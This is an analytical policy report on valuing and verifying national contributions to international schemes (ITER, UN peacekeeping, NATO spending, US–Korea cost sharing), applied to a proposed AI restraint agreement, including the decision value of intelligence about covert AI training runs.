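From 2007 through 2023 the United States contributed more than $2.9 billion to ITER, adjusted for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). By the end of 2023 ITER had credited it with 103,688 units of in-kind work, worth about €205 million at that year's rate, and the United States had also paid about €520 million in cash. Together these come to less than a third of the $2.9 billion. Some of the difference is work in progress that hadn't yet earned credit, and some is design and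 research, so the gap overstates the eventual loss. But in a 2015 set of slides, *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement*, the ITER Organization accepted that real costs might be several times the credited value.

Members accept these terms because fixed values protect each of them from the others' cost overruns, and because in-kind work lets them spend the money in their own countries. US law required any ITER agreement to ensure that the United States would not pay for overruns on components made in other member countries, and that its share of high-technology manufacturing would be at least proportionate to its financial contribution. An ITER component is therefore partly an industrial subsidy, and a member might have paid for some of that industry anyway. ITER doesn't deduct anything for this, and the test-ban rules contain no such deduction either.

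ITER has also had to deal with members that want to hand a job back. A member that transfers a component to the central organisation gives up the credit, but the credit's agreed value might cover only half the cost. ITER therefore charges "additional cash compensation", the difference between the estimated cost of the work and its credit value. In the example above, if the central organisation expected to spend €35 million on the component, the member would owe about €14.2 million on top of the transferred credit. Without this charge, members could keep overvalued jobs and return undervalued ones.

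The system's most obvious drawback is that nobody knows ITER's total cost, because members don't report their actual spending to the central organisation. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* described an estimate of €4.6 billion that covered only the central organisation's own operations and left out the members' components, which made up more than 80% of the total price.

Fixed values haven't kept ITER on time or on budget. The first plan was to finish construction in 2016 for $10 billion. In 2024 ITER announced that full operation would come in 2039 and that the project would cost another $5.2 billion, after an earlier increase of the same size. Repairs to sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and its thermal shield stopped their assembly for nearly two years. The agreed value of a component doesn't include what the other members lose while they wait for it. EU auditors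 have warned that changes in scope and milestones increased ITER's legal, technical and financial risks, according to Science Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

Delay may also explain why cash now matters more than the founders planned. An older page on ITER's website says that the six non-European members would supply 90% of their contribution in kind and 10% in cash. By the end of 2024, the members together had paid €5.35 billion in cash (ITER Organization, 2025) and earned in-kind credit of about 1.81 million units, worth roughly €3.8 billion at the 2024 rate. Components still to come will narrow the gap, but the members also share the cost of the central organisation's staff, who must be paid for every year the machine is unfinished.

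An AI restraint agreement could set fixed values for tasks in the same way, so it would not have to audit the budgets of rival governments. ITER's values have lasted because the items it values, such as magnets, do not change over ten years. The work of monitoring a data centre might change completely in that time, so an AI scheme would need to revise its values much more often, and members would dispute each revision.

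### Standard rates in UN peacekeeping

The United Nations has no army, so it borrows soldiers from member governments and pays those governments one monthly rate per person, whatever they pay their own troops. The General Assembly sets the rate and reviews it from time to time, using surveys of what contributing countries spend. Any figure therefore goes out of date quickly, but the method has been stable for decades.

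The UN pays for equipment at separate monthly rates. A government that maintains the vehicles it provides (a "wet lease") receives more than one that leaves maintenance to somebody else (a "dry lease"). Before a unit leaves home, the UN and the government sign a memorandum listing the agreed people, equipment and services. UN staff inspect the equipment when it arrives and at intervals afterward, and the UN reduces payment for items that are missing or don't work.

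The contributor covers any overrun, as at ITER, but paying every government the same rate also means that some gain money and others lose it. At an invented rate of $1,500 a month per soldier, a government that spends $700 a month on a soldier would gain $800, while one that spends $6,000 would lose $4,500. The first would have a financial reason to send more troops and the second would be making a sacrifice, although the UN's records would show the same payment to both. A single rate also does little to reflect quality, since a well-trained engineer and a poorly trained one might earn their governments the same amount.

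The UN pays contributors in cash instead of cutting their dues. This solves the test-ban organisation's problem with poorer states, whose dues are too small for a deduction to be worth much. Many of the countries that send the UN the most troops, such as Nepal and Rwanda, owe very little in dues. But when large members pay their dues late, the UN is late in paying the governments that supplied the troops.

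The UN also tries to account for danger, which Deni found missing from NATO's published figures. It raises equipment rates for missions with harsh conditions and can pay a premium for some units that serve at exceptional risk. Both adjust a standard rate, so the UN doesn't have to judge each patrol separately.

This method would suit inspectors better than most other contributions to AI restraint. A coalition could pay every government the same amount for a month of a qualified inspector's time and test the inspectors when they arrived. It couldn't set a single rate for information about hidden data centres, because tips vary too much.

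### A lump sum between the United States and South Korea

South Korea helps pay for the American forces on its territory through a series of Special Measures Agreements that began in 1991. The two governments negotiate a total for each agreement and divide it among labour, construction and logistics. Labour covers the wages of the US forces' Korean employees, construction covers buildings and other facilities on the bases, and logistics covers supplies and services such as maintenance and transport. Korea delivers much of the construction and logistics in kind, through Korean companies.

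Korea and the United States negotiate the total Korea owes, so nobody has to value each contribution separately to set it. The total is therefore as much a political judgment about the alliance as an estimate of costs. The accounts then show how much of it Korea has delivered. If the forces cost more than expected while an agreement is running, the United States covers the difference or waits for the next negotiation. If a building costs more than expected, less of the agreed sum is left for other buildings.

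The method fails when the two governments cannot agree on terms. One agreement expired at the end of 2019, while the United States was demanding a much larger payment than South Korea would accept. In April 2020 the US forces put thousands of Korean employees on unpaid leave because there was no new agreement to fund their wages. These employees had no part in the dispute, and the forces needed their work.

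Negotiators can dispute what the total leaves out as much as its size. Korea provides land for the bases rent-free, and the agreed sum doesn't include the value of that land. A Korean negotiator can point to it as an uncounted contribution, and an American negotiator can reply that the soldiers' own pay isn't counted either. A lump sum lets both sides sign without agreeing on what should count.

For AI restraint, a lump sum might suit the United States and China if they remained the only two members of the Executive Council, as the MIRI draft initially provides. With thirty members, every government would want to renegotiate its own figure as soon as another got a better one. A lapse in the agreement would also be more dangerous than it was in Korea, because a gap in monitoring might last long enough to hide a training run.

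### How the four methods compare

None of these methods requires a common budget to cover whatever a contributor spends. They differ in who has to agree on a contribution's value and how often.

| Method | Who sets the value, and when | Who bears overruns | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped offset: test-ban stations | The Commission approves a ceiling before work starts; the secretariat and the state settle the final cost afterwards | The state, unless the Commission agrees to pay more | Credit comes late, and slowly for states with small dues |
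| Fixed value: ITER | The members, in treaty negotiations, in a unit indexed to inflation | The member that makes the component | Values can fall far below real costs, and the total cost is unknown |
| Standard rate: UN peacekeeping | The General Assembly, for all contributors at once, with periodic reviews | The contributing government | Some governments gain and others lose, and payment can be late |
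| Negotiated lump sum: US and South Korea | The two governments, each time they renew the agreement | The United States, for costs beyond the agreed sum | Talks can fail and funding can lapse |

The first three methods also partly avoid the choice between counting inputs and counting outputs. They base the value on what the work costs or should cost, which is an input measure, but withhold some or all of the credit until someone has checked what was delivered. The test-ban secretariat certifies the station, ITER validates the milestone and UN staff inspect the vehicles. A government therefore can't earn credit just by having a large budget, and the common body doesn't have to estimate how many nuclear tests a seismometer has deterred.

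All four methods work only when a government delivers something that someone else can price or count. When the Netherlands refuses to license the sale of a lithography machine, it delivers nothing, and the main cost is ASML's lost sale. The test-ban rules have no category for lost sales, and ITER has no unit for them.

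## How do states inflate their contributions, and what limits it?

When a scheme credits members for the contributions it counts, a member can earn more credit by doing more work or by making the same work count for more, which is often cheaper. A government can relabel money it already spends, overvalue what it gives, claim credit for things it would have done anyway, or move effort from work that earns no credit to work that does. Much of this is legal, and some is unintentional. NATO's spending targets and American military aid to Ukraine have both produced recent examples.

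### How a reward distorts effort

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how strongly an employer should reward a worker whose effort the employer can't see. Their reasoning roughly applies to a coalition and a member government.

In a model with one task, a member does *e* units of work at a cost of *c·e²*/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each unit is worth 1 to the coalition. The coalition can't observe the work, only a count equal to *e* plus random error with variance σ². The member receives a fixed amount plus a credit of β for each unit counted, and *r* measures the member's risk aversion.

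The member keeps working until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at *e* = β/*c*. A higher β therefore brings more work. It also makes the member's credit depend more on chance. A risk-averse member treats that uncertainty as a loss of *r*·β²·σ²/2, and the coalition has to make up the loss if it wants the member to join. The total gain is β/*c* − β²/(2*c*) − *r*·β²·σ²/2, which is highest when

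β = 1/(1 + *r·c*·σ²)

The noisier the count, the weaker the reward should be. If the count is perfectly accurate, σ² is zero and the member should get full credit for every unit. The member should get half credit if *r·c*·σ² is 1, and a tenth if it is 9.

Counts of rare events are noisy. Suppose customs officers in one country stop an average of four smuggled shipments a year, at random times. The standard deviation is two, so the country could easily record two stops one year and six the next without changing anything it does. Tripling its credit to match the count would mostly reward luck. Counting over four years would halve the noise relative to the average, but a coalition worried about covert training runs may not want to wait that long.

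The formula assumes that nobody tampers with the count, but it can be extended to drop that assumption. Suppose the member can also add *m* units of padding, which deliver nothing, at a cost of *d·m²*/2. The same algebra then gives a best reward of β = 1/(1 + *c*/*d* + *r·c*·σ²). If *r·c*·σ² is 1 and padding is a quarter as costly as real work, the best reward falls from a half to a sixth, and the member still reports five units for every one it delivers. Rules that make padding more expensive therefore help honest members too, because the coalition can reward real work more strongly.

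Holmström and Milgrom's better-known result, from 1991, concerns a worker with several tasks. Suppose an export-control office inspects crates and also traces the shell companies that order chips under false names. The coalition can count inspections but has no good way to count tracing. Let *k* measure how far the two tasks compete for the same staff, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If both are equally costly and equally valuable, the best reward for inspections is

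β = (1 − *k*)/(1 + *r·c*·σ²·(1 − *k*²))

With *r·c*·σ² again at 1, the best reward falls from 0.5 when *k* is 0 to 0.29 when *k* is 0.5 and 0.08 when *k* is 0.9. It is zero when *k* is 1, because any reward for inspections would draw all the staff away from tracing. If tracing is twice as valuable as inspecting, the best reward is zero even at *k* = 0.5. A coalition in that position does better to pay for the office and not count its inspections.

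Unlike employees, governments help write the rules, and many would want enforcement to succeed without any reward. Nobody can measure *r* for a government either, so the formulas are useful for predicting the direction of an effect but not for setting actual rates.

### Relabelling existing spending

NATO (2026) publishes a detailed definition of core defence spending, which its target sets at 3.5% of GDP. For the remaining 1.5%, it gives only examples, such as protecting critical infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. *Bang for the Buck?* (2026), a brief from the Swedish institute ISDP, points out that the headline 5% therefore adds a measured quantity to an unmeasured one. The Atlantic Council estimates that 1.5% of the whole alliance's GDP is roughly $825 billion a year.

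In July 2026 NATO expected 17 of its 32 members to reach the 1.5% target that year, nine years before the deadline. It expected far fewer to reach the core target. NATO's published figures leave out progress on the 1.5%, according to ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), so outsiders can't see what the 17 are counting. The easiest explanation for their reaching it so early is that many were already spending the money before the target was set, since governments have always paid for roads, ports and networks. Some have surely also increased their spending on ports and cyber defence since Russia invaded Ukraine.

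Italy explored counting a long-planned €13.5 billion bridge over the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland, as NATO spending, but disavowed the plan. Kington (2025), in *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending*, reported that officials considered classifying the bridge as strategic because it would ease access to bases on the island. In August 2025 the transport minister, Matteo Salvini, called it "evidently dual use for reasons of security". The Italian investment bank Equita called the idea "opportunistic accounting" and estimated that construction would cost about €4 billion a year at its peak, or 0.2% of GDP. In peak years, that would have met about 13% of Italy's target of 1.5% of GDP.

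The US ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, then objected publicly to counting "bridges that have no strategic military value". The Italian transport ministry replied within days that the state had already financed the whole bridge without defence funds, and that using NATO resources was "not currently on the agenda". Kington took this as a promise not to count the bridge, although "currently" does not rule out counting it later.

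The bridge got more attention than a larger relabelling that went through. Italy spent about 1.5% of GDP on core defence in 2024 and decided in March 2025 to reach 2% by the end of that year. *Meloni’s Defence Policy* (Marrone, 2026) found that the defence ministry's budget rose by only 7%. The rest of the increase came from counting more items, such as pensions paid by the social security institute, the deployable part of the Carabinieri (a police force with military status), and digital, cyber and space projects from the national recovery plan. Italy's integrated defence budget for 2025 was €35.5 billion, but it reported €45.3 billion to NATO. According to Marrone, it is still unclear exactly what makes up the difference of almost €10 billion.

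Some of this recount was probably fair. NATO's definition includes military pensions and police units that can deploy with an army, so Italy may have been reporting too little before. But the recount gave the other allies no additional soldiers or equipment.

SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that compiles its own military spending figures from open sources, doubts NATO's totals. NATO said that all its allies reached 2% of GDP in 2025, but SIPRI counted only 23. NATO's figure for Canada was $5.0 billion higher than SIPRI's $37.5 billion, and NATO didn't disclose what the extra money covered. SOFX's *SIPRI Flags NATO Accounting Gap as Global Military Spending Hits Record $2.9T* (2026) quotes a SIPRI researcher, Jade Guiberteau Ricard, as saying that allies have a strong political incentive to show commitment, "potentially through inflated figures". These differences don't prove that allies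 inflated their figures, because SIPRI leaves out some categories that NATO may include.

NATO's own revisions are harder to explain that way. Ten allies first reported 2025 spending of between 2.00% and 2.05% of GDP, according to the German broadcaster DW, which could be because their governments budgeted just enough to comply. By July 2026 NATO had replaced the planned figures with actual spending, and ICDS reported that three of the ten had fallen below 2%: Czechia to 1.86%, Slovenia to 1.57% and Albania to 1.48%. Albania had spent about a quarter less than it first reported. NATO had relied on plans when it announced that every ally had met the target, and the correction drew much less notice.

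### Overvaluing what a state gives

When a government gives away something it already owns, it has to choose a value, and several are defensible. As an invented example, suppose an army donates an armoured vehicle that it bought for $1 million in 1990. The vehicle's net book value, which is its value in the army's accounts after depreciation, is $100,000. A new one would cost $3 million. The donor could claim any of these three figures.

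The US Defense Department overvalued military aid it gave to Ukraine. From 2022 it sent weapons from its own stocks under a power called Presidential Drawdown Authority and charged their value against a fixed allocation. Axios' *Pentagon says accounting error frees up $6.2 billion for Ukraine military aid* (2023) reports that the department discovered the error on 31 March 2023. In many cases the armed services had used the equipment's replacement cost instead of its net book value. The Department of Defense (2023) put the overvaluation at $2.6 billion for the 2022 fiscal year and $3.6 billion for 2023, or $6.2 billion in all. Baldor and Copp (2023) reported that this was about double the early estimates.

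Nobody has shown that the services overstated the values on purpose. The error made the United States look more generous, but it also used up the allocation faster, so Ukraine received less equipment than the allocation allowed. Leading Republicans on two House committees complained that the extra aid should have reached Ukraine before its 2023 counteroffensive. Other members of Congress distrusted the correction. In July a group of senators wrote to the defence secretary about the "so-called 'valuation errors'", according to *Hawley, Colleagues Demand Answers from Biden DoD on Ukraine Aid Accounting Error* (2023), published by Senator Hawley's office. They had some reason to look closely, because the lower valuation let the administration send more weapons from the same allocation.

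In its estimates of aid to Ukraine, SIPRI avoids having to choose a value for donated equipment by counting only actual payments, including what donors spend to replace the equipment. Payments are easier to check than estimated values, but a country that gives Ukraine tanks and never replaces them gets no credit for them.

Members of an AI restraint agreement would face the same choice whenever they donated used equipment. If a government gave the technical body a five-year-old computing cluster to analyse inspection data, the purchase price would far exceed the cluster's current market value, because AI chips lose value quickly. Net book value would be a reasonable default if every member depreciated its chips at the same rate.

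### Counting what would have happened anyway

NATO's rules for core spending include no test of additionality, so an ally can count eligible spending that it would have made without the alliance. A proposal to widen the 1.5% category shows how much this can matter.

Before the Ankara summit, the Atlantic Council recommended that NATO count private as well as public spending, because companies own much of the infrastructure that the category is meant to protect. The count would include spending already required by regulations such as American rules for electricity transmission between states and the EU's NIS2 rules on cybersecurity. In the same recommendations, the Council asked NATO to design the categories so that the goal is "neither unattainable nor already met".

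Those two recommendations conflict. A German power company has to comply with NIS2 whether or not NATO counts the expense. If NATO adopted the proposal, Germany would immediately move closer to its target without any power station becoming safer.

There is a reasonable argument for counting the costs that a strict security law imposes on a country's own companies, because the law also helps its allies. If NATO counted only public money, governments would have a reason to subsidise security even where regulation would be cheaper. One compromise would be to credit the costs that new rules impose, but not those that existing rules already imposed when the scheme began.

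Counting only increases over a baseline gives less credit to countries that acted early. Suppose country A spent 100 on export controls before a scheme started and spends 110 now, while country B has gone from 10 to 40. A is credited with 10 and B with 30, although A spends almost three times as much. A government that expects a baseline year also has a reason to postpone spending until after it. For AI restraint, this would be unfair to the states that already have strict controls on chips and chip-making machines, which are the states a coalition most needs.

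If Italy had tried to count the Messina bridge, its allies could simply have asked whether the state had decided to pay for it before the 1.5% category existed. The transport ministry answered that question when it said the state had already financed the bridge in full. This test works for large projects with public budgets, but not for routine work, where nobody writes down what an agency would have done otherwise.

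### Moving effort to what scores

When a ministry moves staff from uncounted to counted work, the counted figure rises, but the loss to the uncounted work doesn't appear in any table. Evidence of such shifts is therefore thinner than evidence of relabelling, and much of it concerns incentives rather than proven cases.

States do shift their budgets to meet spending targets. According to SIPRI, the United Kingdom continued to cut its development aid in 2025 to raise military spending from 2.4% to 2.5% of GDP by 2027. Whether this is a distortion depends on how useful the aid was. If some of it helped to keep fragile states stable, it may have contributed to British and allied security, even though none of it counted as military spending.

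NATO's counting rules give allies a more specific incentive to send aid for Ukraine through funds that NATO manages. Under the current definition, payments to approved NATO trust funds count, but direct military aid to Ukraine doesn't. A government with €100 million to give therefore gets credit only if it sends the money through a fund, even if Ukraine needs shells sooner than a fund can buy them. Allies haven't always applied the rule in the same way. In 2024 Denmark was on track to meet the 2% target partly because it included aid to Ukraine, which many allies did not, according to Semafor's *Why NATO’s 2% target may be missing the mark*.

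Governments can also delay their contributions. Perot (2025) notes that several allies, including France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, reportedly opposed a required increase of 0.2% of GDP a year. Without yearly steps, an ally can put off most of the increase until the last years before 2035. Perot adds that the 2029 review falls at the end of Donald Trump's term, so reluctant allies may do the minimum until then and see what the next administration wants. A coalition that checked AI enforcement on fixed dates would invite the same behaviour.

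### How well the remedies have worked

A closed list fixes in advance what members may count, and NATO's definition of core spending comes close to one. It excludes war damage payments and civil defence. It counts spending on police and coast guards only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment, can operate under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. All allies must approve the list of trust funds that count.

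The list didn't prevent Italy's recount, which used categories that the definition allows or might allow. But it limits how often a government can recount, because Italy can start counting its military pensions only once. Marrone thinks that allies are unlikely to accept another recount on the way to 3.5%, so Italy will need real investment. An open category like the 1.5% has no such limit, because governments can claim new roads and networks every year.

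For projects with both civilian and military uses, the Atlantic Council's *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025) proposes counting only the military improvement. The cost of strengthening a civilian bridge to carry tanks would count, but the full cost of a new high-speed railway would not. NATO already uses a version of this rule for core spending. It counts the military part of airfields and weather services only if the ally can account for it separately or estimate it. Such estimates give governments some room to exaggerate, but much less than counting the whole project would.

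Fixed prices, like those ITER uses for its components, prevent donors from valuing their own contributions. The Pentagon's error shows that a rule about how to value contributions is a weaker limit than a fixed price. The department's standard was net book value, but some of the military services used replacement cost. If a table had listed one dollar figure for each type of missile, the mistake would have been easier to spot. However, fixed prices are hard to set for new kinds of work.

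The test-ban organisation must approve a station before a state builds it for credit. Approval at that stage helps because a government finds it much easier to drop a plan than to withdraw a figure it has already published. Whitaker likewise objected to the Messina bridge before Italy had counted any of it. But he represents the alliance's most powerful member and the bridge is a famous project, and no ambassador can examine the road budgets of 32 countries. Whitaker said that NATO now has "monitoring mechanisms" that it lacked after the 2014 summit, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. These seem weakest where allies most need them, since Perot observes that the annual plans apparently leave out the 1.5%.

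Outside auditors can do little without detailed records. SIPRI can show that its figure for Canada differs from NATO's, but it can't explain the difference because NATO doesn't publish a breakdown. The Pentagon found the $6.2 billion through its own oversight, then gave Congress the details of every transaction for both years, so critics had records they could use to dispute the correction.

Rival states would be less open. SIPRI estimates that about 79% of Russia's national defence budget for 2025 was classified, up from about 73% the year before. If a member of an AI restraint agreement hid its enforcement budget in the same way, auditors could not verify its claimed spending. They would have to check things they could see, such as whether inspectors got into a building or whether the chips listed on a register were present. This is another reason not to base credit on spending in an agreement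 between the United States and China.

A discount counts a doubtful claim at less than its full value, following the logic of the Holmström–Milgrom formula. NATO uses a cap instead. Allies may count up to 1.5% of GDP in loosely related spending, so relabelled spending on things like roads can make up at most three-tenths of the 5% target. The cap limits how much inflated claims can add, but up to that limit a doubtful euro counts as much as a euro spent on air defence. With a discount of, say, 70%, an ally would need more than three euros of loosely related spending to match one euro of core spending.

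Discounting members' estimates penalizes honest members as much as dishonest ones, and members who know the rate can raise their claims to make up for it. If a coalition halves every estimate, a government can double its own. Discounts therefore work best when someone has verified the quantity of a contribution but its usefulness is uncertain, as with a thousand real inspections at sites where nobody expected trouble.

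### The case for broad categories

Strict rules can exclude useful work. The Atlantic Council authors who want tighter definitions still defend the 1.5% category. A brigade can't deploy if the bridges on its route are too weak or the ports are jammed, and a cyberattack on civilian networks can cut off military commanders. NATO's eastern members have faced repeated sabotage and attacks on energy infrastructure. Counting only tanks and soldiers would give their governments no credit for fixing these weaknesses. Marrone also accepts that the transport links Italy would use to move troops to the eastern flank belong in the category, although he considers the Messina bridge militarily irrelevant to NATO.

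Broad categories also help governments agree. Perot calls the 1.5% essentially "a creative accounting exercise", designed to reach 5% and give Trump a symbolic win. On that reading, the inflation helped secure a commitment to raise core spending to 3.5%. It may have been worth accepting if the allies would not have agreed to the core increase without it.

That defence is persuasive for NATO, where most members were already increasing their budgets because of Russia, but it is weaker for an agreement on AI. A NATO member that relabels a road as defence spending still has an army that its allies can inspect in peacetime exercises. A coalition that accepted ordinary cybersecurity spending as enforcement could report rising contributions every year even if nobody was looking for hidden chips.

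Still, a closed list for AI would soon be out of date. A government might try to develop a new way to detect covert training runs that isn't on the list, and it should get some credit for the work even if the method fails. NATO's core definition similarly counts research on equipment that never goes into production.

Unusual work can be counted without hiding a lack of core work if the two are reported separately. ISDP recommends something similar for NATO, with separate figures for headline defence spending, wider defence-related spending and the military capability gained per unit of money. In an AI agreement, one column might cover chips traced and inspections completed, and another might cover items such as better scanners at ports. The difficulty is political, because leaders at The Hague wanted a single number to announce, and they have less reason to contribute work that doesn't count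 toward it.

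## What is intelligence about a covert training run worth?

One way to value intelligence about a covert training run is by the decision it changes, which is usually whether to send inspectors. In a simple case this gives a definite number, but the number depends on how often the source is right, and researchers have published few estimates of that. The cost of intelligence is a poor guide to its worth, because a satellite image of a hidden data centre costs no more to take than an image of a warehouse. Counting reports is no better, because one good tip can matter more than a thousand irrelevant images.

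### What each kind of intelligence can detect

Satellites work well for detecting large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large chillers to remove the heat (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

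Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that a single analysis is weak evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart add that a violator could split a run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

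Electricity records can reveal a load that stays high day and night, but a state can usually get them only from its own utilities. A steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine instead of a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre.

A power meter does much better at a site that the coalition already monitors. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication between chips about once a second, so its power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator didn't try to hide them. The best disguise they found hid training in up to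 73% of five-minute readings, but over a day the detector still caught at least 87% of disguised runs at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale tests, the disguise also forced the operator to use 93–267% more compute for the same result. The researchers had no measurements from a real large facility, and other work with a similar cycle would also set off the detector.

Signals intelligence and human sources don't depend on the size of the building. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that agencies intercept communications, follow payments for chip rentals and watch who is hiring researchers. But he expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace.

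Whistleblowers are useful because frontier training has involved many people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 529 listed contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Each could report a violation, but a government could choose a small, loyal team, and automation may shrink the team further. Scher and colleagues rated verification methods by judgment rather than by measured detection rates. They rate whistleblower programmes "very useful" for international verification of clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, and give satellites no rating for clusters of 100 or fewer.

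### The value of a report

Only the power-meter study gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate against an operator who is trying to hide, and it concerns known sites. The figures in the following example are therefore invented.

Suppose the coalition thinks there is a 2% chance that a site hides a prohibited run. An inspection costs 1 and is certain to prevent the loss of 20 that a missed run would cause. Without an inspection, the expected loss is 2% of 20, or 0.40. This is less than the cost of inspecting, so the coalition does not inspect.

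A member then offers to watch the site. Its sources raise an alarm 80% of the time if there is a run and 5% of the time if there isn't. Out of 1,000 such sites, 20 would hide a run, and the sources would raise an alarm at 16 of those and at 49 of the other 980. After an alarm, the chance of a run is therefore 16 in 65, or about 25%. Inspection is worthwhile when that chance is above 5%, so the coalition inspects.

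Across the 1,000 sites, it would spend 65 on inspections and lose 80 from the four runs its sources missed, for a total of 145, or 0.145 per site. The expected loss without the reports was 0.40 per site, so each report is worth 0.255.

In general, let *p* be the chance of a run before the report, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *c* the cost of an inspection and *L* the loss from a missed run. If the coalition would not otherwise inspect, but would after an alarm, the report is worth

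*V* = *p·d*·(*L* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)·*f·c*

Intelligence about a covert training run is worth the gain from the runs it catches minus the cost of inspecting innocent sites. In the example, a source that was never wrong would be worth 0.38. A source that did as well as the power meter does against the best disguise, catching 87% of covert runs and wrongly flagging 0.1% of innocent sites, would be worth about 0.33.

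The value also depends on how suspicious the coalition already was:

| Chance of a run before the report | Expected loss without the report | Expected loss with it | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.145 | 0.255 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the coalition starts out thinking a covert run is 0.2% likely, an alarm raises that only to about 3%, so it still wouldn't inspect. At 30%, it would inspect whatever the source reported. The intelligence is worth most at 5%, where the coalition is least sure whether to inspect. So the same work by an agency can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how likely everyone else already thinks a run is.

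### Scarce inspections, vetoes and time

A loss of 20 is far too low for the danger Scher and colleagues have in mind. But if the loss in the example were above about 234, the coalition should inspect the site even when the source had found nothing. The source's report would then be worth nothing, because it would not change the decision.

That odd result assumes the coalition can inspect as often as it likes. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. Suppose a country has 100 suspect sites, each with a 2% chance of hiding a run. If inspectors picked 20 at random, they would reach 20% of the hidden runs. With the member's reports, they could visit the six or seven sites that had set off an alarm, use the remaining inspections on others, and reach about 83%. When inspections are scarce, intelligence is valuable mainly because it helps the coalition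 choose which sites to inspect. If there were 1,000 suspect sites, though, about 65 would set off an alarm, and inspectors could visit only 20 of them.

The assumption that an inspection always averts the loss is also generous, because the United States or China could veto an inspection, even one on its own territory. With a 50% chance of a veto, the report in the example would be worth about 0.13, unless it also led to something else, such as sanctions.

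Inspectors might also arrive too late. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents can reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, and the host has 24 hours to open the site after the Council approves an inspection. So the most useful intelligence about a large site would come before the run, while someone is building the facility or buying the chips. A late inspection would still be useful, because the draft sets its limit below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect models to be dangerous. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would need about 117 days, which leaves plenty of time to stop it, but satellites are unlikely to find it.

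### When two states have the same tip

Suppose two members report the same site based on the same satellite pass. Either report alone is worth 0.255, and the two together are worth no more. If the coalition credits each in full, it gives 0.51 in credit for information worth 0.255.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a standard way to divide such a sum. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. Here, whichever of members A and B joins first adds 0.255, and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half of 0.255, or 0.1275.

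Crediting only the first member to report would be simpler and would encourage speed, but it can be unfair when reports are useful only in combination. Suppose two members each have a weak source that raises an alarm at 80% of sites with a covert run and 40% of sites without one. After one alarm, the chance of a run is about 4%, so the coalition wouldn't inspect. If both sources independently raise an alarm, the chance is about 7.5%, and the coalition would inspect. Together the two sources are worth about 0.086, though each alone is worth nothing. The Shapley split gives each member 0.043, whereas crediting each report with the value it added on arrival would give everything to the second member to report.

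The Shapley split has its own loophole. If A passes its tip to a friendly government, C, before anyone reports, three members hold the same tip and each gets 0.085. A and C together then collect 0.17, while B's share falls by a third. To prevent this, the coalition would have to know where each tip came from, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to disclose.

### A report that found nothing

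A report of "nothing found" can be valuable. In the row of the table with a 10% chance of a run, the coalition would inspect by default. If a good source finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.3%, and the coalition can skip the inspection. The source's entire value in that row, 0.475, comes from avoiding unnecessary inspections.

Such a report is also easy to fake. A member that never looked could report "nothing found" and be right nine times out of ten. If the coalition believed the report and skipped the inspection, it would save 1 but face an expected loss of 2. Even an honest report gives no information about a 2-megawatt site if it comes from a satellite search that misses every data centre below 10 megawatts.

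One remedy, which nobody has tried for AI, is to credit a member's search only if the member can show that it works. The technical body could measure the member's detection and false-alarm rates by asking it to pick out declared data centres, whose locations the body already knows, from a set of unlabelled images. The test would not work on the United States or China, because both receive the full register under the draft.

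### Keeping sources secret

The body that awards credit would want to know where a report came from in order to judge it, but a state that reveals this may lose the source. If only six people knew about a hidden site, even reporting its address might expose the informant.

The MIRI draft addresses the problem but also makes it worse. It requires the division that receives intelligence to protect state secrets, and Scher and colleagues cite existing intelligence partnerships as a precedent. Such partnerships commonly apply "originator control", which bars a recipient from passing information on without the supplying state's permission. But Article X also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so if Japan reported a suspected site in China, China would receive the report. A Chinese whistleblower would face a similar risk, although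 the draft offers anonymous channels and makes it a violation to disclose a whistleblower's identity without authorisation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has long depended on national intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from them. They explain that the IAEA doesn't do its own spying because states that authorised an international body to spy on them would face a new intelligence risk. According to Scher and colleagues, member states' satellite images and documents helped the IAEA in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment. The IAEA also demanded a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after an intelligence tip.

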